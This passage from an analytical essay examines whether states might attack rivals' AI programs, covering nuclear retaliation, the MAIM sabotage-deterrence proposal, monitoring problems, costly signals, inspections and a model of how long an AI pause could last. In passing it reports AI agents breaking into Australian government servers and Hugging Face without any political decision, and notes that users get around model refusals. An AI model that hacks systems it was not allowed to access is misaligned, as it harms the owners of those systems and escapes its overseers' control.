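A lagging state could also lose a great deal while keeping its nuclear deterrent. Fearon accepts that better targeting and cyberattacks could help a state take or hold territory that its rival does not consider vital. If AI made Taiwan much easier for the United States to defend, China could suffer what its leaders consider a serious loss while its own cities remained safe. That might lower p2 enough to worry them, but probably not enough to make attacking the United States look wise.

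Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. If Beijing feared that an American first strike would soon be possible, it might attack even if engineers knew that the American strike would fail. Miles Brundage also warns that a state in this position could feel compelled to strike first.

If Fearon is right, the answer is to make nuclear forces harder to destroy. For China, that would be much less risky than bombing American data centers. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a similar approach for the United States, called "AGI Rideout". They would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI weapons, without relying on winning the race or slowing it down. But Fearon acknowledges that new warheads and hidden launch sites could frighten the other side in turn.

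### Will leaders believe the danger in time?

A government that thinks superintelligence is impossible has no reason to attack a rival to prevent it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument that powers will forcibly stop their rivals from building superintelligence into three claims. The first concerns what China would expect to happen to itself if a rival built superintelligence. If most of China's advisers still doubt that current methods can produce AGI, Beijing may never weigh attacking against waiting.

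Disbelief may not last, and a government that changes its mind late has fewer choices. In 2026 Besk could respond to a growing lead by building chip factories, training engineers or seeking an agreement. If it waits until the leader's AI is visibly improving itself, it may have only weeks to respond. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if an intelligence explosion were evident.

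But evidence that clear might arrive too late to be useful. Katzke and Futerman note that an attack would have to come before the leader finished building superintelligence. Outsiders can barely measure how much AI is speeding up AI research today. A cautious government might therefore still be checking the evidence when an attack stopped being worthwhile, while a less cautious one might attack because of a temporary spurt in progress.

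Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody can tell what rivals have. She suggests that faster and more open progress could be safer because it would give governments a shared understanding of the technology. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because companies that rush neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed, but laboratories have recently been disclosing less about their largest models.

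### Catching up instead

A lagging state doesn't need to destroy the leader's AI if it can soon have its own. Chinese developers have stayed roughly half a year behind by copying proven methods, and theft could close the gap faster. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

An attack might even slow the attacker's own AI progress. If China stopped American research by bombing or sabotage, Chinese laboratories would have to discover more for themselves, and American companies would probably publish less afterwards.

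The leader could also recover. Its engineers would still know how they built their models, and copies could be in several places. xAI said it built its first large data center in Memphis in 122 days. Replacing many thousands of destroyed chips would take longer, because few factories can make them. Still, r could easily be small unless the attacker kept striking, and repeated strikes would be much harder to keep from escalating into general war.

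These arguments are weaker if progress speeds up sharply. A six-month gap could become too large to close if AI started doing most research and the leader had many more chips. Laboratories could also keep their best systems private, leaving less to copy. Hu Xiaofeng's 2016 objection also applies, since a war might begin before the follower caught up. A state that relied on imitation would need some warning before imitation stopped working. The clearest sign might be a growing gap between the leader's unreleased models and anything the follower's spies could obtain.

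### The risk of nuclear war

The two-period model ignores nuclear retaliation. Suppose retaliation would do Besk harm equal to 50 times the value of everything the two states are now disputing. With the earlier numbers, if the shift is certain and an attack would prevent it for good, Besk gains 1.6 and gives up 0.5 by attacking, for a net benefit of 1.1. A 2.2 percent chance of retaliation would cancel that benefit. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

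That calculation changes if Besk thinks losing the race would be as terrible as a nuclear war. Earlier, Arland put its risk of losing its independence to the leader at about 5 percent, and Besk put its own at about 29 percent. If both considered losing their independence as bad as nuclear destruction, and an attack would remove all of the danger, Arland should accept no more than a 5 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, but Besk could accept up to 29 percent. If the attack removed only half the danger, Besk's limit would fall to about 17 percent. But a nuclear war would kill many people, while most would survive a loss of independence, so even Besk should probably set its limit much lower.

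Rendall and colleagues note that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted some danger of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and they think a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted, and he left Khrushchev time to back down. A blockade wouldn't work the same way against a rival's AI program, because a blockaded data center could still train a model.

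Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side can raise the risk of nuclear war until the other gives way. The side that cares more about the outcome therefore has an advantage even if it is weaker. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could usually win whether or not it cared more. A lagging state that feared for its survival might expect the leading state to give way over a few data centers. But the leading state might see an attack on its territory as a threat to its own survival and refuse.

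Katzke and Futerman suggest that a lagging state could try to limit the war by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or, at the extreme, small nuclear weapons. Neither side would want a full nuclear exchange, so the attacker might gamble that the leading state wouldn't start one. MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, relies on sabotage. A smaller attack is less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation but may do too little damage to prevent the shift in power, so there may be no attack that is both large enough to work and small enough for the leading state to tolerate.

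A war could also start without anyone deciding to attack an AI program. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Once the two countries were fighting, data centers and chip factories would be obvious targets, even for a government that didn't believe in superintelligence.

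## Deterring a breakthrough by threatening sabotage

A lagging state wouldn't have to attack if the threat of attack persuaded the leading state to slow down. That is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

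### The proposal

A state racing to build superintelligence could lose control of the system, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the rivals would sabotage the project to prevent either outcome, and that a state expecting sabotage has less reason to race.

MAIM's proponents call it the default condition because it needs no treaty. States already spy on one another's technology, and companies train their best models in data centers that are hard to hide. Their paper describes MAIM as already in place, but Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* claims only that it will become the default as governments recognize the danger. The second claim is easier to defend, since a threat can't deter a state that has never heard it.

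The threatened actions escalate from espionage to covert sabotage that spoils the training of new models, then to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. Starting with the mildest actions gives the leading state a chance to stop or negotiate before the damage becomes severe.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why with a formula for a nuclear first strike. The attacker has a chance π of destroying the rival's arsenal and winning a prize V. If it fails, it suffers damage D from retaliation, and the attack costs I either way. Attacking is better than waiting only if

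V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a 90 percent chance of success makes the attack worthwhile for any prize above about 12. At 10 percent, the prize would have to exceed 910. Weapons that survive a first strike therefore make it pointless by lowering its chance of success. The paper finds no equivalent in a race to AGI. It assumes that a leader with AGI under its control would dominate its rivals completely, leaving them nothing to retaliate with. On that assumption, a threat has to take effect before the project succeeds.

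*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes several ways to make this less dangerous. States would explain which AI projects they consider threatening and how they would respond, and would avoid hardening their own projects so heavily that rivals took it as a bid for dominance. They would later add data center inspections and checks on chip locations. The original proposal also recommends building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can verify one another's restraint more reliably.

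Some of this conflicts with another aim of the original strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Criminals can more easily steal from a laboratory that foreign spies can watch. IAPS notes that people who favor MAIM would have reason to oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies.

### Can rivals see each other's progress?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other closely enough for deterrence to work. He argues that the proposal relies too much on tracking chips, computing power and data centers, when a better algorithm or a way to learn from less data could matter just as much. Senior officials under both Biden and Trump said that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report it. Spies would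 have many sites to watch, because at least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, many in several locations.

Spying can raise tensions too. An agent who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably steal some of its methods, so the laboratory's government can't tell whether its rival is spying to keep the peace or to win the race. A government that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false evidence that its program is behind.

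Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone has proposed MAIM. They add that cyber commands will prepare to disrupt rival data centers anyway, since that is their job. This is a fair answer to people who think a race without MAIM would be calm. But a government that has publicly promised sabotage, rather than only prepared for it, may feel that it has to act even when its evidence is poor.

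They also think frontier AI is easy to monitor for now, because the data centers are huge and give off a lot of heat, and most laboratories have lax security. But a rival can't tell from the heat what the chips are doing, so it would have needed a source inside OpenAI to notice the company's cutback in August.

### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

A state that watches a rival's AI can make two mistakes.

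| | The rival is close to a breakthrough | The rival is not close |
|---|---|---|
| **The state sabotages** | It may stop the breakthrough, at some risk of war | **False alarm:** it risks war over nothing |
| **The state waits** | **Missed breakthrough:** it may face a dominant rival | Nothing happens |

Arnold gives examples of a false alarm and a missed breakthrough. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might overlook a powerful new model design until it is too late to respond.

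A government can reduce either missed breakthroughs or needless attacks by accepting more of the other. Suppose Besk gets worrying news about the leader's AI 100 times, and the leader is close to a breakthrough in 10 of those cases. If Besk attacks only on very strong evidence, it might attack in five of those 10 cases and in two of the other 90. If it lowers its threshold, it might attack in nine of the 10, but also in 18 of the 90. It would then catch four more breakthroughs but launch 16 more needless attacks, and two-thirds of its attacks would be mistakes.

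Where Besk should set the threshold depends on how bad it thinks each error is. If sabotage would work, Besk gains by acting when

p > C / (C + L)

where p is the probability that the leader is close, C is the harm from a needless attack, and L is the harm that Besk avoids by acting in time. If C and L are equal, Besk should act only when p is above 50 percent. If it thinks L is nine times as large, 10 percent is enough. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence will therefore act on much weaker evidence than one that expects a stronger competitor.

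The leader may also respond to a low threshold. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to success, and so considers attacking first. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a similar objection. They expect each side to study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

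### Does a clearer view calm or alarm?

Only better evidence reduces both errors at once, which seems a good argument for openness. Kreps argues for faster, more open progress, citing the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's forces and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps assumes that governments and rival companies could see test results and the scale of training, though she doesn't ask laboratories to publish their code. She suggests that records of computing and energy use could help confirm a company's claims. She also thinks AGI could prevent misunderstandings by simulating how each side would interpret a blockade or sanctions. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences. She concedes that a state that discloses its progress could lose out to one that doesn't,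 and that leaders might trust a simulation that was wrong.

The RAND study of preventive attack found that leaders feel more pressure to use force when they believe AGI would shift the balance of power. A convincing demonstration from an American laboratory could persuade Chinese leaders that it would, and give them one less reason to wait.

Whether openness calms a rival depends on what it reveals. If Besk thinks the leader is 14 months ahead, learning that the true lead is eight months should calm it, but learning that the lead is 20 months and growing will frighten it. The Corona satellites reassured the United States because they showed that the Soviet Union had few missiles. The KGB's computer model, by contrast, alarmed Moscow with results showing, probably correctly, that the Soviet Union was losing ground.

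Kreps's Cold War evidence doesn't separate uncertainty from other causes of crises. The superpowers had disputes over Berlin and Korea, and might have had crises there even if each had known exactly what the other had. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would leave time to build habits of openness. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do nearly every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, laboratories may reach AGI before governments have agreed on what to disclose.

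### What counts as a bid for dominance?

Even a government that could see everything its rival was doing would have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. The leading state can add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so no single step seems worth a war.

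Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists human staff. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from 26 percent to 95 percent and a few people still approved the results, the company could truthfully deny that it had crossed the line.

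David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could choose an earlier line if those projections proved wrong. An earlier line would leave more time to respond, but more harmless projects would cross it.

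They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". These examples show that vague threats can work, but a government might never notice a forbidden training run, whereas it would notice at once if its power grid failed. Threats can also be too vague. In the podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks was asked whether superhuman skill at hacking or biology alone would trigger sabotage, and he answered that it would depend.

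In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that there will be a single moment to watch for, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He also thinks many of its benefits will take years to appear, since scientists have to test discoveries and factories have to make products. If he is right, MAIM has no clear trigger, but rivals also have less reason to attack, because no one step would give the leading state control over them. Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden threshold might still act on that belief.

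### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined leading country, which could rebuild or spread its AI training across many sites. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the leader is more vulnerable than this suggests. The supply chain for advanced chips is so fragile that a great power could block it for months or years. Protecting every part of an AI program would also take time and money that the leader would rather spend on research. Delaney, writing later for IAPS, adds that if the leader suspected tampering, it might not trust its own models with military work.

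These weaknesses may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage much harder. If cyberattacks also stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Without milder options, a worried state would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Iran's nuclear program is the nearest test so far. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against the program. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate the program away have not succeeded so far. The attacks did delay the program, and MAIM aims only to buy time. But Iran, unlike the United States, couldn't retaliate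 with nuclear weapons.

Rehman and his coauthors make a different objection, that sabotage might fail to deter even if it worked. A leader that gives in to the threat loses its program anyway, so it may do better to continue and risk the sabotage. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader and finishing the project costs 10. The leader should then continue unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of success. If it expected successful sabotage to bring another 50 in losses, through wider damage or a longer conflict, that threshold would fall to 60 percent. The threat therefore works much better if sabotage would do harm beyond ending the program, but harsher sabotage is also more likely to start a war.

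Hendrycks and Khoja don't think MAIM has to stop the leader completely. The threat could steer it away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and make it spend money on protection. If the leader kept going despite repeated warnings and minor sabotage, its rivals would at least know more about its intentions. But they could misread those intentions, since a leader that hardens its data centers against attack may only be afraid of its rivals' threats.

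### Could it stay limited?

In 2018 the Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that such threats could deter Chinese sabotage. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a serious risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected that, they wouldn't believe China's threat of sabotage.

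Hendrycks and Khoja hope the ladder would prevent a sudden jump to war. They also argue that racing for total dominance is itself aggressive, so disrupting the attempt is self-defense. They expect more governments to accept this as the danger becomes clearer, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But in a crisis, the victim's response depends on how it sees the attack. An American president who regarded AI as ordinary commerce would treat sabotage of an American company as unprovoked.

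Mazarr thinks the comparison with the Cold War counts against MAIM. Nuclear peace depended on conditions in which neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the expected response to a rival's progress. He would rather protect AI programs against attack, much as Frelinger and Mueller would, but MAIM requires those programs to stay vulnerable.

In his article for IAPS, Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at 60 percent. If it carries out those attacks, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working. If each figure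 were 10 points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if each were 10 points higher, it would be 39 percent. The estimate includes only cases in which China attacks, so it leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the threat alone deters the United States.

Delaney thinks the United States would be more likely to back down if China also agreed to limit its own AI. If China attacked but kept racing, it would appear to be trying to win, and the United States would have much less reason to accept a slowdown.

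### Telling sabotage from malfunction

Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and AI agents sometimes do things nobody told them to do. A government that suffers a failure or an intrusion may therefore struggle to tell whether a rival ordered it. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who was responsible, because the risk of losing a project deters its owner either way. But they also want early sabotage to warn the leading state that it has crossed a line. If that state blames the failure on faulty software, it won't receive the warning. It could also blame a rival for a real accident and retaliate.

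In 2026 intrusions by AI agents made this a practical problem. In *US v China*, an opinion article for the Straits Times, Alpert notes that news of an OpenAI model hacking into Australian government servers broke on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington in September. He calls it the first incident to raise the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without a political decision. Australia is an American ally. If an American agent had broken into Chinese government servers that week, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

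*Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, cites the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for the United States and China to create a joint early-warning system. Another Standard editorial, *Beyond the shadow war*, describes an automated military surveillance system that wrongly identified a commercial Chinese container ship as a secret carrier of nuclear materials. Both are opinion pieces, and neither shows that an AI incident has yet caused a crisis between Washington and Beijing.

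BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University are concerned that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline on which each side could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

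A hotline would help most when a government had caused a real accident and wanted to say so quickly. It would be less useful under MAIM, because a government that had secretly ordered sabotage could also call and claim it was an accident.

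## Reassuring a rival that fears being left behind

A hotline can clear up a misunderstanding, but a lagging state may understand the leader and still fear how the leader will use its AI. The leader can try to reduce that fear by promising not to threaten its rival's survival. This runs into the commitment problem, because the rival has to decide whether to attack before it can find out whether the leader will keep that promise.

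Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make a believable promise of restraint, meaning that it would not trample other countries even if its AI made that easy. They think governments should weigh this approach against other ways to prevent a war, but they don't claim it is the best one.

### Why a promise is hard to believe

A penalty that looks large today may matter little to a country with superintelligence. If the United States agreed to forfeit a trillion dollars for breaking its word, the loss would be serious now, but much less so if AI had made its economy many times larger. Its present behavior is also a poor guide to how it would act with superintelligence, because other countries can still push back today.

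Intentions can change too. Beijing might believe that the current American president has no wish to dominate China and still worry about the next one, or about what the current one would want once domination became easy.

### Four costly signals

A government can make a promise more credible by doing something costly. Patell and Guest divide these signals by when the government incurs the cost and whether its later behavior affects that cost.

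| Signal | When the leader pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on research to make AI systems obey a rule about sovereignty |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | A commitment to keep funding that research every year |
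| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Advanced chips placed in another country, which could seize them |

A rival learns very little from a leader's sunk and installment costs, because a leader that planned to dominate would pay them too. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader 30, and the research costs 10. Domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. Either leader would spend 10 to avoid the war, and the aggressive one could then go on to gain 100, so Besk couldn't tell from the spending which kind of leader it faced. AI companies also have their own reasons to want models that follow rules, so Besk might assume they would have done the research anyway.

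Tying hands works better in principle because it penalizes only a leader that breaks its promise. In this example, though, the penalty would have to be at least 100, and damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and other countries might be too weak to do so. Patell and Guest think the United States would still lose something, since it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one.

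They find reducible costs more promising because these don't depend on anyone's opinion of the United States. For example, the leader could put chips in a country it doesn't control and keep using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The leader might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The risk of losing the chips would restrain the leader only if it valued them more than domination, and nobody knows how many chips that would take.

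### Making domination impossible

A leader could instead try to give up the ability to overpower others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that can't design new superweapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or systems that can do these things but refuse to, even when the government asks.

If a rival were sure of such a guarantee, it would have no reason to fear the leader's AI. But users still find ways around the refusals companies build into their models, and anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply train the refusals away. The rival would also need to know that the leader had no secret AI systems without the guarantee, which might require tracking most of the advanced chips in the country.

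An AI system barred from weapons work could still invent materials or methods that weapons designers later used. It could also help build a successor without such limits. A developer might try to make each generation pass the limits on to the next, but that would be technically very hard, and it could make mistakes in the systems' goals impossible to correct.

### What could start now

Patell and Guest propose several measures that the United States could begin without a technical breakthrough. They think each measure would be too weak alone, but several together might be enough.

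- **Diplomacy.** Private assurances cost almost nothing, so they prove little. Regular talks can still show whether American aims are changing and whether a rival is considering an attack.
- **Rules for AI systems.** Developers write documents that set out how their models should behave. These could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, and the government could require a public process for changing them.
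- **Appointments.** A president could give senior military posts to people with a record of restraint.
- **Oversight of secret weapons.** Congress could learn more about weapons that AI helps to design, and the Pentagon could promise to use them only in response to aggression.
- **War powers.** Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike or a covert operation.

The wording of a war powers law would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill applied to combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered a swift attack by autonomous weapons. Existing law also lets a president delay telling Congress about some covert actions, and Patell and Guest warn that the exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely.

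Some of these steps could alarm a rival. If the Pentagon suddenly rewrote its rules for secret AI weapons, officials in Beijing might conclude that the United States was about to have such weapons. Patell and Guest also discuss chips with built-in limits on what they can train, but that technology may need several more years of work.

They are much more cautious about three other ideas. One is to place chips or other assets with a third party, as described above. Another is to build "active shields", weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Either side could fool a shield that had to recognize an attack, so a simpler restriction, such as a missile that shuts down over a rival's territory, might be easier to trust. The third is automatic punishment, such as cutting the power to military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike. A false alarm could then disarm the United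 States just when it needed its defenses.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they aren't sure it should. These ideas might matter if a preventive war seemed close and milder measures had failed.

### Why a rival's doubts help

Reassuring a rival would be hardest if it were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Real governments are less sure, so the United States has less to prove.

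Besk, for example, put the danger it faced at about 29 percent, based on an 80 percent chance that the leader would gain a commanding lead, a 60 percent chance that the lead would be decisive, and a 60 percent chance that the leader would abuse it. Suppose Besk would attack if the danger were above 20 percent. To prevent an attack, the leader would only have to persuade Besk to lower its estimate of the chance of abuse to about 40 percent. If Besk were certain that the leader would gain a decisive lead, that estimate would have to fall below 20 percent.

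A promise also doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up. Besk might accept weak guarantees for three years if it thought it would have equally good AI by then. If the lead were growing, Besk would no longer expect to catch up, so the leader would have to offer stronger guarantees just as its power made them harder to believe.

### Resilience instead of promises

Mazarr puts less weight on promises. His plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, centers on preparing American society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI that escapes human control. The United States and China would also formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would be open about its intentions, avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others, improve its intelligence on foreign AI, and keep investing so that it didn't fall behind.

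Mazarr wants the United States and China each to be confident that it won't fall far behind, but he concedes that they trust each other too little for pledges to remove their fears. His plan also relies on his view that AI will improve gradually, so a sudden breakthrough could undermine it. And China can't easily keep up while the United States has most of the advanced chips and restricts their sale.

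Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy that requires less political change. Their AGI Rideout strategy combines a more resilient AI industry with defenses against an enemy's AI weapons. It aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep future leaders' options open. Washington could start at once because the strategy doesn't require trusting a rival or making promises to it.

But Rideout does little to address the lagging state's main fear. If American data centers could survive sabotage, China would lose one way of stopping a bid for dominance and gain no new reason to trust American intentions. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller accepts that a country can't both fully protect its AI program and reassure others by leaving it vulnerable, but he argues that most protective measures add little offensive power. That is convincing for spare data centers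 and better computer security, but less so for defenses against a rival's weapons, since China might fear that they would also work against its nuclear missiles.

A lagging state could adopt the same strategy. If Besk moved its missiles around and improved its cyber defenses, it would have less to fear, whatever the leader intended. Rideout may therefore calm Besk more when Besk adopts it than when the leader does.

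### Inspections and their dangers

Governments could also agree to limit AI development and check that both sides complied. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one such proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029 and, once AI had reached the level of top human experts, pause development from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its chips, inspectors would count them and audit data centers, and all training would take place at sites the inspectors could check.

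The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance can also threaten a country's security. An inspector who counts the chips in Besk's data centers would learn where the buildings are and perhaps how they get their power. If the agreement collapsed, the leading state could use that information to attack the data centers. Weaker inspections would protect Besk, but they might miss a secret program.

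AI makes this trade-off especially hard because the same systems serve businesses and armies. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Mueller, argue that checking whether states obey limits on AI would expose both military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead form a "cartel" to enforce standards that make military AI easy to recognize, such as separate hardware or digital watermarks. These standards could help rivals judge each other's armed forces, but a civilian laboratory could still build superintelligence.

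### How an agreement can run out of time

Gan, an economist, asks how long a pause could last. In his model, a leader and a follower stop developing stronger AI but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind and has mostly been copying the leader. If it cheats while the leader complies, it progresses quickly at first, then slows as less remains to copy. It catches up after 12 months, so the leader has to discover the cheating and respond before then.

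However, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and a secret program with more chips would run faster. After two years of compliance, the follower would be no closer to the leader in capability, but if it then started cheating, it could catch up in less than six months.

The two countries need more monitoring to catch cheating sooner, but neither will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, a pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and cheating is worth 3.2 if the other side doesn't respond in time. A country caught in time gets only 1, because its rival starts racing too. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent. The table compares what that much monitoring would cost each country with the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing.

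| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to draw level | Cost of enough monitoring | Can the pause continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 just before month 19, so the pause could last less than 19 months, far short of Plan A's five years. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last nearly 32 months. If it cost twice as much, neither country would agree to a pause. If the agreement also required both countries to do the same safety research, the pause could last about 25 months, because the research would make it safer and therefore more valuable. If a country needed two months to restart its program after discovering cheating, the pause could last only 11 months.

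The threat to restart also has to be believable. A country that thought a race would probably end in catastrophe might prefer to keep waiting, and its rival could then cheat without fear. Even when all the conditions hold, the two countries might still race because each expects the other to.

Most of Gan's results concern cheating by the follower, but a lagging state would worry more about cheating by the leader. He assumes at first that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If the leader's growing stock of chips shortened that time too, and a year's worth of secret progress at full speed were decisive, the limit would be about 12 months instead of 19.

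These dates are illustrations, because Gan chose the values of winning, cooperating and monitoring without evidence from real governments. He also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes and leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, which would make an agreement harder to reach. The dates are less reliable than the general point that a pause gives both sides less and less time to react if it lets them keep adding chips. In the model, a freeze on new chips would stop that time from shrinking, but both countries would have to give up much more.

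### The diplomatic record

The United States and China are a long way from inspections. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November. Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two presidents agreed to use the term.

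Chinese accounts were more restrained. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published shortly before the summit, described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during economic and trade talks. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Beijing's statement called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The name is only weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but it fits their habit of treating AI as a broad technology rather than a race to superintelligence.

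On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen around a summit on November 18 and 19. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings. Whether the exchange due by November took place remains unconfirmed.

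Nothing announced so far limits the AI that either country can build or how they can use it. The incident channel could help after an accident. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is what a lagging state fears.

American laboratories have gone further in public. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), from the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

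Outside evaluators could help confirm that a company had slowed down, but neither company has promised to slow down by a set amount, and neither can bind the Pentagon or a future president. Chinese readers may remember that Anthropic argued in May for tighter chip controls and a larger American lead, and suspect that it wants to slow the race only after securing its position.

In Gan's model, American companies with a six-month lead could pause together for about 12 months before China overtook them, even without China's agreement. Such a pause could reassure Beijing, provided it could confirm that the companies had stopped.

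### What would reduce the fear most

Halving any one of Besk's three figures would cut its danger from 29 percent to about 14.

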